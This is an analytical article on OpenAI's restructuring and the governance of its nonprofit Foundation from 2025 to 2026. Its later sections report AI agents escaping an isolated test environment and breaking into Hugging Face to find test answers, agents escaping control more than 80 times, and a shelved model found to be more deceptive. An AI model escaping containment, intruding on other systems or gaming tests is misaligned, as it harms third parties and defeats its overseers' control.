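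The SSC's approval right has a weaker basis. It depends on a contract between the PBC and the Foundation, and the committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Not for Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish both documents and was still asking in September 2026. The PBC and the Foundation can amend the contract or change the committee's authority without Bonta's permission. They must promptly send him any material amendment to the contract and tell him in advance about material changes to the committee's authority.

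Another contract requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology the Foundation reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. In principle, the SSC could use this contract to get its own engineers and examine models independently.

The Charter has the least protection. The PBC must publish it as the principles it will use to pursue the mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office called one of the key concessions, but the Charter is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. Not for Private Gain welcomed the concession but accepted that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally. If the PBC refused to help a rival close to AGI, it might have to answer to the two attorneys general for breaking a promise, whereas under the 2019 structure the refusal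 would have breached the company's own operating agreement.

### What the charity received for the profit caps

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. Before the deal, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2% of the business and had the right to all profits above the caps. Not for Private Gain noted that in January 2025 OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the nonprofit a stake of about $30 billion, or between 9% and 19% of the company.

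Whether 26% was a good deal for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. thezvi cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps limited investors to about $272 billion in total. A rough comparison can be made by assuming that investors would have received the first $272 billion and the nonprofit everything after it. If OpenAI eventually distributed $272 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, whereas a 26% share would bring it about $71 billion. The two arrangements would be worth the same to the nonprofit if OpenAI distributed about $370 billion. If OpenAI distributed $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received more than $4.7 trillion under the caps, but a 26% share would be worth $1.3 trillion.

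Levine's estimate predates OpenAI's later fundraising, and thezvi thinks it was too low even then. If the limit was $500 billion, the nonprofit would have done better under the caps once distributions passed about $680 billion. Under either estimate, the charity gave up most of its claim on enormous success in exchange for more money if OpenAI did only moderately well. thezvi calls this a theft of at least $250 billion. That figure depends on how likely one thinks enormous success is, but investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion because they thought it had a real chance of it.

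Bonta's agreement not to object relied in part on OpenAI's representation that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit.

The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares later at a set price. It pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. At that valuation, the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report by The Information cited by Obsolete. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

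Not for Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed. It described the condition as a tenfold rise within 15 years, so a charity that delayed a profitable model might miss the deadline and lose a large sum. It raised the concern that this incentive could bias the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

OpenAI, however, says the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds the target when the warrant expires, after 15 years. If so, reaching the target early would earn the Foundation nothing extra, and delaying a model by a few months would lose it little. A disaster before the warrant expires could make it worthless. The warrant still encourages risk, because the Foundation gets nothing from it if the price rises ninefold and a great deal if it rises twentyfold. The old claim to profits above the caps also rewarded enormous success, but it had no deadline.

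### AGI and Microsoft's license

The nonprofit lost its reserved right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights had depended on OpenAI's own judgment of when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft had reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

Under the new agreement, which Microsoft (2025) announced on the day of the recapitalization, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. Even then, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

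The panel therefore had power over a commercial contract, but not over AGI. Even if the panel had agreed that OpenAI had built AGI, the charity could not have withheld the system from Microsoft for that reason.

Six months later, even the panel's commercial role had largely disappeared. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed, according to Willison. But on 27 April they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's license through 2032 became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison and The Decoder concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

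The Foundation can still stop OpenAI from releasing an AGI that the SSC considers unsafe. It can no longer decide to keep a safe AGI out of commercial use, except by appointing PBC directors who agree. The published terms do not specify whether Microsoft could use a model that the SSC had refused to release.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit manages it | The PBC's board runs it, with the nonprofit as a shareholder | The PBC's board runs it, and the Foundation appoints that board |
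| Directors' duty | Mission first | Balance of profit and mission | Mission only on safety and security, balance on the rest |
| Power to halt a release | Nonprofit | PBC | Foundation's SSC, as well as the PBC |
| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the nonprofit | The nonprofit's shares and spending | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the agreed terms |
| Governance of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No reservation | No reservation |
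| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

### Is the control real?

Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Not for Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it was still contrary to the charitable mission. In remarks that thezvi quotes, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit since at least November 2023.

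Jennings's description is accurate for safety and security decisions, but OpenAI can still weigh profit against the mission in other decisions. Weissman is right that the nonprofit had a poor record of using its power. When it tried to impose its judgment by dismissing Altman, it failed. But that record does not make the new powers illusory, and the SSC's authority to halt a release is more precise than anything in the December plan. The evidence best supports Not for Private Gain's verdict that the two officials recovered much of what OpenAI had proposed to take from the charity, but the charity still ended up with less control than it had before.

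The best argument on Weissman's side is that the people who hold the new powers would be using them on their own board. At closing, the Foundation had nine directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Eight of the nine people voting on whether to replace the PBC's directors would therefore be members of the board in question. Shareholders in an ordinary company could vote such directors out, but Class N stock largely prevents the PBC's shareholders from doing so, and the Foundation, as a charity, has no shareholders.

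*Not for Private Gain* concluded that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal to the PBC, Class N stock would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*, reported that in February 2025, while trying to fend off Musk's takeover bid, OpenAI considered giving the nonprofit special voting rights. Companies often use such rights to keep their founders in power.

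OpenAI says the shared membership avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success aligned. This argument has some merit, since a separate Foundation board might know too little about the business to supervise it. A company also needs a board that shareholders cannot easily remove if it is ever to give up profit for safety. But the same protection would also help directors who never intended to make that sacrifice keep their seats.

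The two officials tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. Within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's existing directors had to leave the PBC's board, and directors who stayed on both had to take annual training in their separate duties, partly from the PBC's chief compliance officer. Most of the PBC's directors had to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight as plausibly not independent: Altman and three who ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could profit from its work.

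Todor Markov, one of the former employees who had opposed the December plan, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission, even if they also sit on the PBC's board, and that the attorneys general can enforce it. Because so few of the directors are independent of the PBC, that duty is the main safeguard against the Foundation's board using its Class N powers to protect itself.

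## How the Foundation's control has worked since (November 2025 to December 2026)

Within weeks of the settlement, Not For Private Gain warned that how OpenAI used the new structure could matter more than the structure's legal terms, and proposed five things to watch over the next year. Directors who sat on both boards should take their separate duties seriously and explain publicly how they managed them. The Foundation should appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise, and a chief executive who was independent of the PBC and understood safety. It should give the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) full-time staff and outside experts. OpenAI should also tell the public more, starting with the value of the Foundation's warrant, the scope of the SSC's powers and how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment.

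### New directors and old conflicts

The clearest progress has been on the board. On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee. He does not sit on the PBC's board, so he is the second separate director that the memorandum required the Foundation to have within a year.

Critics of the restructuring marked its first anniversary with an *OpenAI Report Card* that gave the company little credit for appointing Christiano as a director. They noted that the appointment came about six weeks before the deadline, during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices, and suggested that it was a public relations move. That may be so, but his vote counts the same whatever the reason for his appointment. He also has the expertise that *Not For Private Gain* had asked for, which matters because the Foundation's strongest remaining powers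 concern safety.

In July, finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards, largely offsetting the gain. The Foundation now has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the PBC's board. If replacing a PBC director takes a majority of the full board, Christiano and Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, would need four of those nine to join them. Without Vélez and Vince, they would need only three. Kolter also needed four allies at closing, when he was the only director outside the PBC's board.

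The evidence on how directors handle conflicts of interest is less reassuring, and much of it comes from documents that emerged in Musk's lawsuit. According to the report card, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, and Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally held equity in Cerebras. OpenAI was also in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, in which Altman had a stake worth about $1.7 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an AI company that is a commercial partner of OpenAI. A US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's dealings.

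The critics call this a pattern of self-dealing. A stake in a supplier does not by itself show that a director steered business to it; that also requires knowing whether he took part in the decision and whether the terms were fair. D'Angelo's stake bears most directly on safety, because he sat on the SSC at closing and delaying a model could reduce what OpenAI spends on chips. The attorneys general had partly addressed the problem by barring directors who are not independent, including Altman, from the PBC's audit, compensation and nominating committees, but the PBC's board still decides who is independent.

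### Has the Safety and Security Committee stopped anything?

The best test of the SSC would be a model that the PBC's managers wanted to release and the committee refused to approve. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

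Jain cited the company's own standards in explaining the delay, but did not say whether the SSC ordered it, approved it or merely heard about it. If the managers made the decision themselves, they deserve credit for it, but the delay would not show that the committee can overrule them. The SSC's power matters most when managers think a model is good enough and the committee disagrees.

Not For Private Gain had proposed that the attorneys general require written records, made at the time of important decisions such as releasing a model, showing that the SSC had considered only the mission. Such a record for GPT-6.1 Astra would show who made the decision and why.

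The committee also needs staff who can find out what the company is doing. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect its part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees without them. The report card expresses doubt that the SSC has enough support, citing OpenAI's closure of four safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. OpenAI closed the first two in 2024, before the settlement, so part of this evidence is older than the report card implies. The teams also belonged to the operating business, so their closure does not show how many people work for the SSC. But the closures still matter because the committee relies on the business for information. This is especially true of Preparedness, which OpenAI closed shortly before its most serious known safety failure.

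The Foundation has hired more staff during 2026, according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But critics wanted a chief executive with the expertise to question the PBC's safety decisions, and thought Altman should be ineligible for the job. Staff who choose grants would not satisfy them.

### The missing word "safely"

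The report card also accuses OpenAI of quietly dropping safety from its mission during the restructuring. The wording changed in the charity's annual tax return. Fortune reported in February 2026 that the return for 2023 described OpenAI's aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024, released in November 2025, gave the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

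The charity's articles of incorporation have used that wording since April 2020, so OpenAI removed the word from a description of its purpose without changing the legal purpose. The memorandum requires the PBC to adopt the version of the mission without "safely", and the 21 days' notice applies to changes in that version, so the memorandum does not protect the old description. The directors' duty to put the mission first on safety issues comes from a separate clause of the PBC's certificate.

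The critics are right that the change is unwelcome, since a tax return is one of the few places where a charity must regularly tell the public its purpose. OpenAI also dropped the words about financial return just as it was removing the limits on its investors' profits. But the new wording did not reduce the powers of the Foundation or the attorneys general.

### Musk v. Altman

While the attorneys general negotiated, Musk was trying to undo the restructuring in court. He had helped to found and fund the charity, and he mainly complained that Altman and his colleagues had taken it for private gain. In March 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, because Musk had not shown that his donations had likely created a charitable trust.

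Musk, a donor to OpenAI, took his case to trial in the spring of 2026, and the jury rejected his claims in May. The verdict removed the most prominent private challenge to the restructuring and left the October 2025 terms in force. It did not settle whether the Foundation's directors are now fulfilling their duty to the mission. The attorneys general are responsible for enforcing that duty.

The trial also gave OpenAI's other critics new evidence. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch belongs to the coalition that had petitioned Bonta in 2025, cited evidence from the case when it urged him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. It wanted him to check, before the company sold shares to the public, whether the Foundation was independent enough to protect its charitable assets. Bonta's office was by then investigating OpenAI again. It confirmed this in reply to a public records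 request, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune by Bracy and Orson Aguilar.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into another company. The target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. California later alleged in a lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets.

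The models were experimental and unreleased, so the SSC's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. Even if the SSC's approval right extends to testing, the committee can act only on what it knows. OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. Part-time directors had little chance of finding out that hundreds of agents had escaped if the company's own staff did not know.

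Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI on the 30th, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. Bonta says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaping agents in the weeks before the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable". He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

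A year earlier, Bonta had said in his *Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". If his later allegations are true, those concessions did not ensure that OpenAI prioritized safety in its research.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reported him as saying that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against their instructions. The company had separately asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, by requiring shutdown controls and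 independent audits. The report card responds that OpenAI's own reforms remain voluntary.

Pusateri has a point about other companies. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits posted a complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as the two OpenAI entities. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes AI agents from more than one developer acting without human control. Tyler Whitmer, who helped write the follow-up letter on OpenAI's restructuring, is one of its lawyers. But Bonta's allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions does not depend on whether other companies have the same problem.

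### Why the legal basis of the suit matters

The title page of Bonta's complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that many people share. These are not charity laws, and they can apply to an AI company that no charity has ever controlled.

Opponents of the December 2024 plan had warned that attorneys general supervise charities and would lose their reach over a PBC. But Bonta has now sued the PBC directly, without having to argue that the Foundation failed in its duty to oversee the company. If he wins, a judge could order changes to how OpenAI tests its models. The memorandum gave him no power as direct. It lets him ask questions and receive notice, but not run the company's safety program.

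The critics' warning still holds for decisions that don't violate anyone's legal rights or mislead anyone. Consumer protection law cannot make OpenAI stop competing with a safer rival or give up profit for humanity's benefit. Only the duty to the mission could require either, and in most of the PBC's decisions that duty now competes with shareholders' interests.

The penalties alone would be a weak deterrent if a court counted violations narrowly. Bonta seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so one violation for each of 80 incidents would cost the Foundation and the PBC at most $400,000 combined. Counting each misled customer as a violation would produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets, even though Bonta is responsible for protecting them.

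According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had disclosed only 27 incidents to the public. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most a third of them. Bonta also alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

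These allegations bear on Not For Private Gain's request for more transparency. Bonta had a right to quarterly meetings with PBC executives, but he still thought he needed subpoenas, and then a lawsuit, to learn what had gone wrong. He could demand documents, while the public, who are the charity's beneficiaries, must rely on the annual disclosures that the settlement requires and whatever else OpenAI chooses to publish.

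### The planned share offering

By July 2026 OpenAI had filed initial paperwork to go public. Bracy and Aguilar, whose coalition had petitioned Bonta, wrote that the company might be worth as much as $1 trillion. They asked the SEC to pause the offering or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its unusual structure.

Bracy and Aguilar's main point was that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% stake, which consists of ordinary shares, and still choose the board, because its power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock. They presented this as a danger to investors, who would own a company controlled by a charity that had no money invested in it and had a legal duty to something other than the share price.

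The same arrangement mostly helps the mission. If the Foundation sold its shares, it could halt a profitable model without losing money, and it would not have to choose between funding its grants and keeping its power. But it would give up the votes that help it protect PBC directors from removal, and possibly its right to sue directors who ignored the public benefit.

The SSC's approval right rests on a separate contract, so Bracy and Aguilar go too far in describing the Foundation's authority over safety decisions as another power of Class N stock. An investor who wants to know how easily the Foundation could stop a product would need to see that contract as well as the certificate.

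Going public would also let far more people sue to enforce the PBC's duty to balance profit and mission. At a valuation of $1 trillion, plaintiffs would need to own a combined $2 million of stock, down from $20 billion. A small group of former employees or a sympathetic fund could own that much, although they would still face a legal test that favors directors. Investors who think OpenAI gives too much weight to safety could also sue.

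New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI issued enough stock for the new investors to own a tenth of the company, the Foundation's 26% would fall to 23.4%, and the share of other investors' votes needed to remove a director would fall from about 90% to 87%. One offering of that size would weaken the Foundation's control only slightly, but repeated fundraising could weaken it much more.

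### The largest charity in the United States

The Foundation has become extremely rich despite dilution. On 1 December 2026 the New York Times reported that it was the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, with about $167 billion. The figure comes from a tax filing and gives its assets on 31 December 2025, before OpenAI's valuation rose further. About $140.2 billion was equity in the PBC, and the other $26.8 billion was the estimated value of the Foundation's rights to more shares. The Foundation had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand.

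The filing values the Foundation's rights to further shares at almost a fifth of the value of its existing stake, which partly answers one of Not For Private Gain's questions. The rights are worth that much even though the warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold. They give the Foundation a large financial interest in OpenAI's success, although the charity may one day have to hold the company back.

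Grants have grown more slowly than assets. The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved another $1 billion in commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The low figure for 2025 is partly excusable, since the Foundation received its stake only in October and cannot spend shares until it sells or borrows against them. But the new commitments are only 4% of the $25 billion that it promised when the restructuring closed for health research and AI resilience, its term for protecting society from AI's risks.

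Nearly all of this wealth depends on the company that the Foundation is supposed to restrain. If halting a model cut the PBC's share price by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on paper, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. The directors on the SSC must ignore that loss when they decide whether a model is safe. The grants may raise a similar problem, because the best AI safety research could expose faults in OpenAI's own products. Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might be biased against funding such research.
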